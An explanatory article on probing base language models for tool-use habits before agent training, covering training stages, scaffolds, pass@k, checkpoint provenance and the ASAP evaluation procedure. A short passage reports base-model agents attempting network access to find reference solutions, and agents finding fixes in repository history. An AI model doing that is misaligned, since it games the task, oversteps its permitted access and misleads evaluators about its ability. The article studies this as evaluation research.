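# Probing base language models for tool-use habits before agent training

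## Base models, agent scaffolds and what counts as a habit

A base model is a large language model trained to continue text but not yet tuned to act as an assistant. Given a suitable opening text, some base models can work in a terminal, search documents and call functions, and researchers can record which commands and procedures they use. Probing a base model for tool-use habits means recording this behavior and asking which regularities in it existed before anyone trained the model as an agent. Most published work on base models as agents instead measures how often a model succeeds, or how well it is likely to do after further training. Those experiments are useful to anyone studying habits, but it is easy to confuse a model's success rate with its habits.

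### Training stages

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the texts in the training corpus more probable. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Base models produce shell commands only through this procedure.

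Developers now train language models in several stages, which *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly natural text. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens of selected data on code, mathematics and question answering, including some instructions and written-out reasoning. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The result is the base model. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce example responses. The model then trains on pairs of better and worse responses and undergoes reinforcement learning, which rewards its own successful attempts. The Allen Institute released the intermediate and final checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so outsiders can probe the model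 between stages. An agent-tuned checkpoint is one whose post-training included tool-using tasks.

Models used to learn agent behaviour only in post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) observe that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, but agent records make up a tenth of the mixture in their own mid-training recipe at NVIDIA. A model described as "base" may therefore already have been trained on records of agents at work.

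### The loop, and one task presented two ways

A model only outputs text, and a program called the scaffold, or harness, turns that text into actions. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* reduces the scaffold's core to a loop of about a dozen lines. The scaffold sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far. The model generates text until it has written an action, and the scaffold executes it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing action or runs out of permitted steps. The full record of reasoning, actions and results on one task is called a trajectory.

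Terminal-Bench, a common test of command-line agents, provides a template for tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists its four parts: a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment) to work in, tests that check the outcome, and a reference solution. In a very small task of this kind, the container might hold a web application, the instruction might be to raise its request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, and the reference solution would change one line in a configuration file.

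An agent-tuned model receives this job as a structured conversation. The scaffold first sends standing instructions and a machine-readable description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The instruction about the timeout follows, inside markers that identify it as the user's turn. Post-training has made the model very likely to continue with a well-formed request to run a particular command.

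A base model gets the opening of a document:

```
Task: raise the request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds.

$ ls
README.md  app  tests
$ ls app
config.py  main.py  routes.py
$
```

The text breaks off where the next command belongs. `grep -rn timeout app` would be a plausible continuation, and so would `cat app/config.py`. The scaffold has to cut generation off once the command is complete, because a base model may otherwise carry on and invent the command's output as well. (The two `ls` lines also nudge the model towards short shell commands, so the experimenter has already had some influence on what comes next.)

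This difference in presentation can decide whether there is any behaviour to study. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, ran six base models in an agent harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests to grade each fix, and supplied only the task statement. Five of the six fixed nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%, which Yu and colleagues attribute more to familiarity with agent-formatted text than to coding ability. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, got 34.2% from the same Qwen model with a scaffold that presents the task as a text to continue and supplies a few opening steps. All six base models they tried solved some tasks. The two experiments differ in more than format, so the gap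 between 20.2% and 34.2% has no single explanation. Still, a score of zero in an ordinary harness is weak evidence that a base model lacks the skill, and no evidence about its habits.

### ReAct and what has changed since

Supplying example steps is a form of few-shot prompting, in which the experimenter puts worked examples in the model's input without changing its weights. The best-known early use for agents is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which gave Google's PaLM-540B between one and six human-written trajectories of alternating thoughts, actions and observations. For Wikipedia-based questions, the model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer.

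In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, PaLM succeeded in 71% of games with the best set of examples. Its best result with the thoughts removed from the examples was 45%, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type reached 37%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, PaLM succeeded 40% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without them. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 model scored 78.4% on ALFWorld, against 70.9% for PaLM, so even in 2022 post-training appeared to help.

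A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), points out that the ALFWorld examples came from the same class of problem as the test question and that their "thoughts" laid out the coming subtasks. If a model copies the order of steps in such an example, we learn that it can follow a pattern, but not whether it already had the habit of working in that order.

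*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the years since into overlapping periods. Prompting of frozen models dominated in 2022 and 2023, supervised training on tool-use examples took over in 2023 and 2024, and reinforcement learning has grown since. Yao and colleagues had anticipated both kinds of training. Lambert says tool use is now "a trained skill", and cites results for the model Kimi K3 in which the average number of steps per task rises with the amount of reinforcement learning. Post-training can therefore change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds. Without a record of the base model's behaviour, nobody can tell which parts of an agent's working style came from tuning and which were already there.

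### Habit against competence

A habit is a tendency to produce one action, or one order of actions, where others would have worked. It is a rate under stated conditions:

habit rate for action A = (runs in which the model produced A) ÷ (runs in which A and at least one alternative were workable)

To "choose" an action here just means to produce it when the alternatives were open. It implies nothing about deliberation.

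In the timeout task, both `grep` and a short Python script that searches the files will find the right line. Suppose a base model writes the `grep` command in 94 runs out of 100. We can call that a habit only if we know that both methods work in this container and that the model can write both. The second condition is easy to test by writing the start of the Python script and checking whether the model's completions run. If they mostly do, the 94% reflects a preference between two things the model can do. If they crash, it mainly reflects that the model is bad at writing Python searches.

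The decoding method also affects how strong a habit appears. Many experiments use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If a single token decides between `grep` and Python, a model that puts 55% on `grep` and 45% on Python will produce `grep` every time, so a slight preference looks like a fixed rule. Sampling repeatedly at the model's own probabilities would produce `grep` about 55% of the time.

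Qin and colleagues came close to separating style from ability by running two base models three times each on the same 100 repository tasks. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved the task in 42% of runs and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base in 33%, but MiMo also finished without any edit more often (33.7% of runs against 24.3%). When the models submitted a change, MiMo's was correct 63.3% of the time and Qwen's 43.6%. The researchers describe this as a difference in "execution style", with Qwen editing readily and MiMo exploring for longer. I'd be wary of calling it a difference in habit, because a model that made no edit may have been unable to work out what to change.

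### Commands, tools and workflows

Habits can show up at the level of the command, the tool or the workflow. At the command level, a habit is which program the model tends to run, such as `grep` or Python for a search. At the tool level, it is whether the model tends to call a tool at all, and which one. For example, a model with a search engine can still answer from memory. At the workflow level, it is the order in which the model tends to do things, such as whether it runs the failing test before it edits the code.

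A model's choice of tools and the order in which it works can change separately. Tuning might replace `grep` with Python without changing the order of work. The scaffold also limits what an experimenter can see. If it offers only one tool, which runs shell commands, there is little tool choice to observe. A hundred runs of thirty steps give 3,000 commands but only a hundred workflows, and the commands are not independent because each depends on the text of those before it.

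### Why pretraining could leave habits, and who wants to know

The training objective gives a reason to expect habits in a base model. If people who search a directory in the training text mostly type `grep`, a model that predicts the text well must make `grep` probable in that position. The corpus has many such positions, since shell sessions and tutorials contain commands in order and code repositories contain scripts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes human-written issues, questions and discussions as a record of terminal problems, including rare flags and quoting mistakes, and Beam's developers use them as seeds for mid-training data. Singhal and colleagues draw on pull requests, commit histories and build logs. Qin and colleagues suggest that their format suits base models because it resembles shell logs in pretraining text.

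All this makes pretraining a plausible source of habits, but it doesn't show that any particular habit came from pretraining. Published text is also a skewed sample of what people do at a terminal, because tutorials favour whatever their authors teach and issue threads are full of commands that went wrong.

Singhal and colleagues filter their agent records to remove malformed tool calls, repetitive file inspection and cases where the agent found the solution in the repository's history or on the internet. If a base model already shows one of these patterns, cleaning the post-training data may not be enough to get rid of it.

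Others start from an unwanted behaviour in a finished agent, such as looking up the published fix for a bug, and want to know where it began. Qin and colleagues searched 24,000 base-model trajectories and found attempted network access in 144, of which 17 seemed aimed at finding a reference solution. If an agent-tuned version of one of those models did this often under the same conditions, its tuning would be the first thing to investigate.

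### Pass@k and rank correlation

Most of the published measurements are meant for developers who must decide which base checkpoint deserves an expensive round of post-training, so they focus on success. Two statistics recur in them.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers usually make n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

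where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With two successes in eight attempts and k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four attempts and 15 of them miss both successes, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

A model can have a high pass@k and still behave very unreliably. In the SWE-agent scaffold, Qin and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 7.38% and a pass@8 of 24.20% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, but the model solved none of the 500 tasks in all eight runs. Pass@k is especially misleading for habits, because a habit is what a model usually does and pass@k counts a behaviour that occurs only once in k runs. For example, a model that writes a Python search in 3% of runs has about a 22% chance of writing at least one in eight runs.

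Rank correlation measures whether two lists put the same items in the same order. Spearman's version, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Qin and colleagues' results for six base models in two scaffolds make a convenient example:

| Base model | SWE-agent pass@1, % (rank) | OpenHands pass@1, % (rank) | Rank difference |
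|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 (1) | 37.52 (2) | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 (2) | 39.23 (1) | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 (3) | 32.95 (3) | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 (4) | 19.73 (4) | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 (5) | 4.00 (6) | 1 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12 (6) | 4.67 (5) | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. With only six models, each swap of neighbours lowers ρ by nearly 0.06, so the second decimal place means little. ρ also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and Qwen3.5-9B gains eleven points in OpenHands without changing rank. An experimenter could use the same calculation for habit rates, ranking the six models in each scaffold by the share of their searches that use `grep` to see whether the order holds.

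## Choosing a checkpoint and finding out what it was trained on

A checkpoint labelled "base" may already have been trained on agent trajectories. If it searches with `grep`, it may have learned to do so from people's shell sessions or from those of an earlier AI agent, and counting its commands won't show which. When choosing a checkpoint, the experimenter therefore has to determine, as far as possible, whether its training data included agent trajectories.

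### Three kinds of base checkpoint

Qin and colleagues trained an internal model in stages that covered all the relevant conditions. Stage 1 was general pretraining. In stage 2 they lowered the learning rate and switched to a higher-quality mixture with question-answer and instruction data, but still no agent trajectories. They added trajectories in stage 3 and kept them through stages 4 and 5. Someone could reasonably call the checkpoint at the end of any of these stages a base model. A checkpoint like the one after stage 1 is *general*, one like that after stage 2 is *instruction-finished*, and one like those after stages 3 to 5 is *trajectory-trained*.

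General checkpoints give the cleanest evidence of habits learned from ordinary text. If one of them prefers `grep` to a Python search where both would work, and the probe didn't encourage that choice, the preference probably comes from documents that people wrote. However, many runs are unusable. At stage 1, the scaffold could not parse about 11% of the turns that Qin and colleagues' model wrote, and a fifth of the model's tool calls were invalid. These failures may also bias the remaining sample towards simple commands, because commands with awkward quoting probably fail more often than short ones.

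A checkpoint whose training ended with instruction data keeps to a format much better (over 99% of turns were parsable at stage 2) and has still had no deliberate training on agents at work. But in instruction data, an answer to "how do I find a string in a folder?" typically recommends one command, and thousands of such answers could create a preference that is much weaker in raw shell logs. A habit found in this checkpoint predates any agent data but may come from curated answers, some of which another model wrote.

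Trajectory-trained checkpoints usually complete the most tasks, and they are the right starting point for studying what post-training added, but they are a poor basis for claims about what models learn from human text. If such a model always runs the tests before editing, it may have learned this from the agent that produced its training trajectories.

Some data falls between these kinds. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture of 30 billion tokens of background text and 10 billion tokens of agent trajectories recast as question-answer records. For a habit probe, a model trained on this mixture belongs with the trajectory-trained checkpoints, even though the question-answer format suggests an instruction-finished model. The training loss covers the shared context in each record as well as the questions and answers, so the model also learns to predict the trajectory material itself.

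### What developers have disclosed

The open NVIDIA recipe by Singhal and colleagues describes the agent data used in mid-training in unusual detail. Its corpus contains 39.4 billion tokens of agent traces, from more than a million trajectories with about 500,000 distinct requests and 30 million tool calls. The longest run, of 500 billion tokens, included 50.3 billion tokens of traces, or about 1.28 passes over the corpus. GitHub issues and pull requests make up the largest share of the mixture (40.8%), while whole repositories and replayed pretraining data make up 20% each.

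Two details of the recipe matter for tracing habits. NVIDIA reserves its best trajectories for supervised fine-tuning and puts the rest, including runs by earlier teacher models, into mid-training. A habit in the mid-trained model could therefore come from a teacher whose runs don't appear in the fine-tuning data. The model is trained to predict only the agent's own turns, including its tool calls, and not the tool outputs or the opening instructions.

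Singhal and colleagues also break down an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, whose proportions may differ from those of the final corpus. The table ranks scaffolds and tools separately, so the two entries in each row are unrelated.

| Rank | Scaffold label | Share of trajectories, % | Tool name | Share of tool calls, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | codex | 19.39 | bash | 19.6 |
| 2 | openhands | 13.98 | execute_bash | 19.4 |
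| 3 | generic_code_cli | 12.49 | str_replace_editor | 15.6 |
| 4 | gemini_cli | 12.19 | keystrokes | 10.9 |
| 5 | terminus | 11.63 | exec_command | 3.9 |
| 6 | taubench_react | 5.87 | write | 2.8 |
| 7 | swe_agent | 5.37 | browser.search | 1.7 |
| 8 | opencode | 5.23 | shell | 1.5 |
| 9 | mini_swe_agent | 4.10 | read | 1.4 |
| 10 | search_browse | 3.05 | todowrite | 1.4 |

Different scaffolds use different names for similar tools. Judging by their names, `bash`, `execute_bash`, `keystrokes`, `exec_command` and `shell` all send input to a terminal, and together they account for about 55% of calls. `str_replace_editor`, an editing tool, accounts for another 15.6%. If a model trained on this corpus prefers that tool to editing with `sed`, the traces may well be the reason. The breakdown doesn't show how often the traces use `grep` rather than Python, because a `bash` call can contain either.

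Only about a third of the trajectories in the snapshot run past twenty turns, and in 17% the agent takes a single turn. Filtering removed about 1% of the snapshot, mostly unfinished runs, so it can't have changed the overall balance of habits much.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report from IQuest Research on an open-weight model for command-line work, describes a different way of building a corpus. Suitable trajectories were scarce and came from a narrow range of tasks, so the developers used selected trajectories as "behavioral anchors" and drew new topics from pretraining documents to build more than a million task instances in containers. They ran an agent on each instance and kept the valid, complete runs. The million figure is therefore a count of tasks, not of trajectories in the training data. This method could also spread a few working styles across many subjects. In that case, finding a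 habit across varied tasks would still be weak evidence that it came from a wide range of sources.

IQuest-Q1's mid-training mixture combines natural text, question-answer pairs and trajectories. If all three are present throughout, no checkpoint was trained on the question-answer pairs without the trajectories, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two by choosing a checkpoint.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), by the GLM-4.5 Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes three stages of mid-training. The first uses whole repositories with issues, pull requests and commits, the second uses synthetic reasoning, and the third uses long documents and "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories". The third stage also extends the training length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so checkpoints from before and after it would differ in how much of a long session they can use as well as in agent exposure.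 The recipe alone doesn't show whether the released GLM-4.5-Base comes from before or after mid-training, so it is safest to treat its exposure to agent data as unknown until someone establishes this.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports three mid-training stages of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion tokens, with more synthetic agent trajectories in the later stages. Singhal and colleagues point out that its description of the recipe lacks detail. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding structured agent trajectories, many of them synthesized because real ones were scarce, to a mid-training recipe originally aimed at general reasoning. These reports give enough information to rule out the finished mid-trained models as evidence of what a model learns from natural text, but not enough to predict a particular habit.

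Qwen3.5 is harder to classify. Its 35B base model succeeded without example steps, so it had probably seen agent-formatted text before. Singhal and colleagues also list an agentic mid-training stage for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a related model. Both facts are only indirect evidence of what Qwen3.5 was trained on. Experimenters who want to make claims about natural text should leave the model out or state that its exposure to agent-formatted text is unresolved.

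### Agent transcripts in ordinary crawls

A general checkpoint could also have been trained on agent data by accident, because people publish agent sessions and whole trajectory datasets, and a crawler may collect them. Singhal and colleagues found that agent records were rare in pretraining corpora, but such records may be less rare in newer crawls. How much agent text those crawls contain is an open question.

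Public code contains a good deal of material about agents. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agent-related GitHub repositories as a source of tool interfaces and orchestration code. A model could learn from such files what a tool call looks like without seeing a complete session.

An early data cutoff reduces the risk, because text collected before ReAct appeared in October 2022 can contain only a few transcripts of language-model agents. But models trained on such old data also tend to be weak at terminal tasks, and a model that rarely makes progress gives few chances to observe its habits.

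### Four checks, and what they miss

It helps to read the technical report stage by stage, noting where instructions and trajectories enter training, which models and scaffolds produced them, how the developer formatted them, and which parts counted towards the training loss. It is just as important to find out which stage the released "base" weights come from. They may not come from a single stage, since developers sometimes merge checkpoints across stages, as IQuest Research did. A report can show that a model was trained on instructions or trajectories, but it can rarely rule this out, because many reports describe mid-training only in outline and developers may not know everything a web crawl collected.

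**Models with published data and intermediate checkpoints are preferable.** Olmo 3 is a strong candidate because its intermediate checkpoints are public, and Jiang and colleagues list its mid-training mixture as public and free of agent trajectories. On that evidence, the checkpoint before mid-training is general and the one after it is instruction-finished, but the later long-document stage needs a separate check. Marin, another openly developed model family, needs the same checks before use.

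An experimenter who has the training data can search it for the names of scaffolds and tools. `str_replace_editor` is a good search term because it is unlikely to occur by chance. The search will miss trajectories that are in an unfamiliar format or have been rewritten as questions and answers. It will also return documentation about agents, so someone has to read a sample of the matches. A published recipe may not come with the data. Singhal and colleagues, for example, plan to release their processing scripts and training metadata in a future version.

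One way to check whether the model produces chat or tool-call markers unprompted is to sample a thousand continuations from an empty prompt and another thousand from neutral openings, such as the first lines of a README file, and count those with role labels, tool-call tags or reasoning tags. The software must display special tokens, which many programs hide by default. If a thousand independent samples contain no markers, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, since a model with a rate of 0.3% would produce none only about 5% of the time.

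A clean result is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on agent transcripts. If developers computed the loss only on the agent's turns, the model never learned to write the opening of a transcript, so it is unlikely to start one from an empty prompt. It may still produce a perfect tool call once the text looks like a request. A second round of samples should therefore begin with a plainly worded task and no example steps. Even this can miss agent training, because Jiang and colleagues wrote their trajectories as plain chat-style text without special control tokens. Finding markers doesn't prove that the model was trained on agent transcripts either, since they may come from ordinary instruction data or web pages about chat formats.

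**Compare the likelihood of one action in two formats.** The experimenter keeps the task the same and places the same command after a shell prompt and inside a tool call:

```
$ grep -rn timeout app

{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"command": "grep -rn timeout app"}}
```

The score covers only the 20 bytes of the command itself. In bits per byte it is

BPB = −log₂ p(command | everything before it) ÷ 20

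Suppose the command has probability 2⁻¹⁴ after the shell prompt and 2⁻²⁶ inside the tool call. The scores are then 0.7 and 1.3 bits per byte, a gap of 0.6. A model trained heavily on that tool-call format should have a smaller gap. Commands without quotation marks work best, because JSON adds escape characters to quotes and the two versions would no longer contain the same bytes.

Yu and colleagues left tool-call formatting out of their scores to avoid the same effect, since some base models don't know the chat format. Their rankings of base models then agreed better with post-trained performance. They suspect that unfamiliar formatting raises the score most at early steps, before the model has seen many examples of it. The first action is the best place to look for a gap, because after several tool calls even a model that had never seen the format will have learned it from the context.

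Singhal and colleagues' own measurements indicate how large a shift to expect. Their 30B model's score on important agent turns fell from 0.171 to 0.144 bits per byte over the first 100 billion tokens of mid-training, or by 16%. On held-out repository code it fell by only 4%. These scores also left out tool-call formatting, so familiarity with the wrapper can't explain the whole change. (The mixture was mostly other software data, so traces may not explain all of it either.)

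The gap has no natural threshold, so a model's score means little until it is compared with the score of a model of known history, such as an early Olmo 3 checkpoint, and with the same model's score on an invented wrapper that no developer has used. If the model handles the invented wrapper equally well, it is probably just good at adapting to new formats. The check also misses trajectories in formats the experimenter didn't try. For example, GLM-4.5's fine-tuning format puts argument names and values in XML-like tags to reduce escaping in code, and a JSON-only test could miss a model trained on something similar.

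The four checks can all miss the same exposure. A model trained on undisclosed trajectories in plain text might pass the marker test and show no unusual gap. "No exposure found" therefore describes such a checkpoint more accurately than "no exposure".

### Which checkpoint for which question

Some questions, such as how traces affect a model, need two checkpoints. Singhal and colleagues made the right kind of comparison by mid-training the same starting model with and without traces, but they compared success after fine-tuning rather than the commands each model favoured.

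| Question | Checkpoint needed |
|---|---|
| Does ordinary text alone produce this habit? | A general checkpoint with searchable training data, such as Olmo 3 before mid-training |
| Did instruction data introduce or strengthen it? | Checkpoints from the same run just before and just after the instruction data, with no trajectories in either |
| Did agent trajectories in mid-training introduce it? | Two versions mid-trained from the same start, with and without trajectories, at the same context length |
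| Did post-training introduce it? | The last checkpoint before post-training, of whatever kind, and the agent-tuned version made from it |
| Which habits will a developer inherit from a public base model? | The exact checkpoint the developer will tune, even if its history is unknown |

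## Writing an agent task as text a base model can continue

After choosing a checkpoint, an evaluator has to turn each task into a document that the model will continue with actions. In October 2026, Qin and colleagues at Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a detailed procedure for this called ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation). They wanted to know how many tasks a base model can solve, so they added help where models tended to get stuck. Anyone studying habits has to keep track of that help, because a model that explores a repository before changing anything may only be continuing the example steps it was given.

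Base models often struggle with instructions and required formats, so *APTBench* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had them answer fixed questions instead of acting. The questions were made from recorded agent runs, and most followed three worked examples. ASAP also uses example steps, but the model then works in a live environment and has to deal with the results of its own commands.

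### The procedure, step by step

ASAP leaves out the standing instructions and the chat template (the markers that separate turns) and treats the whole run as one growing text.

1. The text opens with the task. Below it come three steps that a post-trained model took on the same task, each with its reasoning, its command and the command's output.
2. The scaffold adds the Markdown heading `## Thinking`, and the model continues from there. In a single call it writes some reasoning as ordinary text and then an action inside XML tags, such as `<bash>` and `</bash>`. Generation stops at the closing tag.
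3. The scaffold executes the action, appends the output inside `<observation>` tags and goes back to step 2.
4. If the model writes `<submit/>` before it has edited a source file, the scaffold refuses once and adds a hint that at least one source file needs an edit. If the model keeps issuing the same action without progress, the scaffold drops the repeat and adds a hint to try a different approach. A second empty submission stands as the model's answer, and a second loop ends the run.
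5. Otherwise the run ends when the model submits or reaches the limit of 30 steps.

Qin and colleagues make these changes as small patches to existing scaffolds, including SWE-agent and OpenHands for repository work and Terminus for terminal work. They leave the tasks and environments largely unchanged.

For the timeout task, a run in this form might look like this. The letters in the margin, which are not part of the text, mark the task (T), the borrowed prefix (P), whatever the scaffold adds during the run (S), and what the base model writes (M).

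```
T | Task: raise the request timeout from 30 to 60 seconds.
P | ## Thinking
P | I'll start with the layout of the project.
P | <bash>
P | ls
P | </bash>
P | <observation>
P | README.md  app  tests
P | </observation>
P | ## Thinking
P | The setting is probably somewhere in app.
P | <bash>
P | ls app
P | </bash>
P | <observation>
P | config.py  main.py  routes.py
P | </observation>
P | ## Thinking
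P | Before changing anything, I'll see how main.py reads its settings.
P | <bash>
P | head -3 app/main.py
P | </bash>
P | <observation>
P | from app import config, routes
P | </observation>
S | ## Thinking
M | Let me find where the timeout is set.
M | <bash>
M | grep -rn timeout app
M | </bash>
S | <observation>
S | app/config.py:12:request_timeout = 30
S | </observation>
S | ## Thinking
M | The timeout is on line 12 of config.py.
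M | <submit/>
S | Hint: edit at least one source file before submitting.
S | ## Thinking
M | I need to change the value to 60.
M | <bash>
M | sed -i '12s/30/60/' app/config.py
M | </bash>
S | <observation>
S | </observation>
S | ## Thinking
M | The timeout is now 60 seconds.
M | <submit/>
```

The `grep` command can reasonably be credited to the model because nothing before it uses `grep`, although three short shell commands had already made another one likely. The edit is harder to credit to the model because it came right after a hint that asked for one, but the model did choose to use `sed`. Most of the looking around before the edit wasn't the model's, since three of the four exploratory steps came from a different model.

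### What the design tests measured

Qin and colleagues tested the format and the prefix on 100 random SWE-bench Verified tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold, with three runs per task. The top row of the table is the standard setup, and each of the other rows changes one thing about it.

| Setup | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@1, % | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B pass@3, % | MiMo-V2.5 pass@1, % | MiMo-V2.5 pass@3, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
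| Markdown with XML, three prefix steps | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |
| JSON only | 4.33 | 13.00 | 14.67 | 30.00 |
| Markdown only | 21.67 | 35.00 | 30.67 | 47.00 |
| XML only | 27.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 52.00 |
| No prefix steps | 24.00 | 41.00 | 28.00 | 46.00 |
| One prefix step | 27.67 | 43.00 | 32.00 | 53.00 |
| Three steps from a new source | 34.00 | 48.00 | 44.33 | 56.00 |

Each pass@1 figure rests on 300 runs. If those runs were independent, a score of 33% would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so small differences could easily be chance. This includes Qwen's 11 additional successes with one prefix step compared with none. With three steps, Qwen had 27 more successes and MiMo had 42 more, which are less likely to be chance.

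The format made the largest difference. Qwen solved the task in 13 of 300 runs with JSON and in 99 with Markdown and XML. Someone who tried only JSON would have concluded that the model can barely work as an agent.

### What the format may supply

According to Qin and colleagues, the formats rank this way because Markdown leaves room for free reasoning, while the tags clearly mark where an action or output begins and ends. Pure JSON requires the entire interaction to fit a rigid structure, which is difficult for base models.

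JSON's escape characters are a further drawback for a habit probe. The command `grep -rn timeout app` needs none, but a ten-line Python script needs one at each line break and usually several more. If a JSON probe found hardly any Python searches, the escaping alone might be the reason.

Formatting the task as Markdown with XML tags also affects behaviour. A `<bash>` tag makes the model likely to write a shell command next. The model can still run Python from the shell, but it has to write an extra wrapper, so the tag favours shell programs. A probe of the choice between shell and Python could offer a `<python>` tag as well. Reasoning before acting cannot count as a habit, because the repeated `## Thinking` heading prompts it every time. Generation stops at the first closing tag, so a model that would have issued two actions in a row looks like one that works in single steps.

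These models' advantage with XML tags may come from the format's resemblance to shell logs in pretraining text, but mid-training could produce the same advantage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family, was mid-trained on deliberately varied tool formats. Tools were described in JSON, XML or Markdown and called in JSON, XML or a typed form of XML, for nine combinations in all. XML calls had a 50% share. The variety was meant to teach the model what tools are for and keep it from overfitting to one syntax. A base checkpoint with this history might well do better with XML tags regardless of what its pretraining text looked like.

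Other developers may have favoured a different format. Singhal and colleagues mixed traces from more than ten scaffolds because training on traces from one scaffold transfers poorly to others, but they rendered them all in one chat template. A model trained on that mixture might do best inside the template that ASAP removes. None of the four formats Qin and colleagues tested used a chat template, so their test can't show whether leaving it out helps every base model.

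Repeating the format test on a general checkpoint, such as Olmo 3 before mid-training, would help show where the advantage of Markdown with XML comes from. If that format still did much better than the others, ordinary text would be the likelier source. If the model solves too few tasks at that stage to compare formats by pass@1, the share of turns that the scaffold can parse would be a better measure.

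### What the borrowed steps may supply

The prefixes come from runs by three post-trained models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. For each task, Qin and colleagues pick one run at random and give its first three steps to every base model as the prefix. Using the same prefix makes the comparison of scores fairer, but it may also cause some of the resemblance between base models.

Qin and colleagues checked that the steps neither contain the correct patch nor directly reveal the solution. In preliminary trials with more than three steps, some prefixes exposed parts of the reference fix, so they limited the prefixes to three. They acknowledge that even three steps can show the repository's structure or open a relevant file. If a base model then goes straight to the right file, those steps may have led it there.

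The prefix can also supply the early commands and the practice of exploring before editing. If a probe borrows three steps, the base model's first action is the fourth in the run, so the probe doesn't show how the model would have started the task. The prefix affects later work less because the borrowed steps all come from the opening phase. They normally contain no edit for the model to imitate, and none shows how to finish.

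Unlike the ReAct prompts of Yao and colleagues, which contained complete solutions to other problems, an ASAP prefix comes from the task being tested and includes the other model's reasoning. A line in that reasoning such as "I'll reproduce the bug first, then fix it and run the tests" would pass a check for leaked solutions because it reveals no part of the patch, but it sets out the order of work for the rest of the run. Anyone studying workflows should remove such plans from the prefix or discard prefixes that contain them.

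Trimming has a smaller side effect on command counts. ASAP cuts each output in the prefix to 3,000 characters, while outputs during the run can reach 100,000. A base model may reopen a file from the prefix only to see the missing part, which would look like a habit of rereading.

MiMo beats Qwen at every prefix length, and Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix brings out ability without distorting the comparison between models. This is a weak test because two models can be ranked in only two ways. MiMo's lead in pass@1 was 4 points with no prefix, 4.3 with one step and 9 with three. The increase could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a prefix helps all models equally.

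To test whether the source of the prefix matters, they had GLM-5.3-Flash generate new openings for the same 100 tasks. No score moved by more than 3 points. Pass@1 rose slightly for both models and pass@3 fell slightly. This suggests that success rates don't depend much on the source, although GLM-5.3-Flash belongs to the same family as one of the three original sources. The result is much weaker evidence about habits, because the base model might copy whatever the prefix opens with, such as `grep` or a Python script, and still solve just as many tasks. Only a direct test for copying can rule this out.

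### What the hints and settings may supply

The design tests did not cover the two hints, so their effect on the scores is unknown. The hint after a premature submission is an instruction to edit a source file, so any edit that follows may be a response to it. The hint after a repeated action may likewise cause the model to switch to another command or tool. Without a log of the hints, an experimenter could mistake this switch for a tendency to change approach when stuck.

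The hints can also hide habits. Qin and colleagues noticed that some base models have a "submit bias", a tendency to submit before changing anything. The final patch doesn't show this tendency if the model complies with the hint, so it is safest to log the first premature submission as an outcome and analyse the steps after it separately. Hints can hide loops too. In the 100-task test, the scaffold ended 9 of Qwen's 300 runs and 24 of MiMo's because of repetition. Under the procedure, the models had already received their one hint in those runs, and the published counts leave out the runs in which a hint worked.

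Sampling settings can exaggerate a preference. ASAP uses a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens more probable and rare ones rarer. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, the program samples from

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

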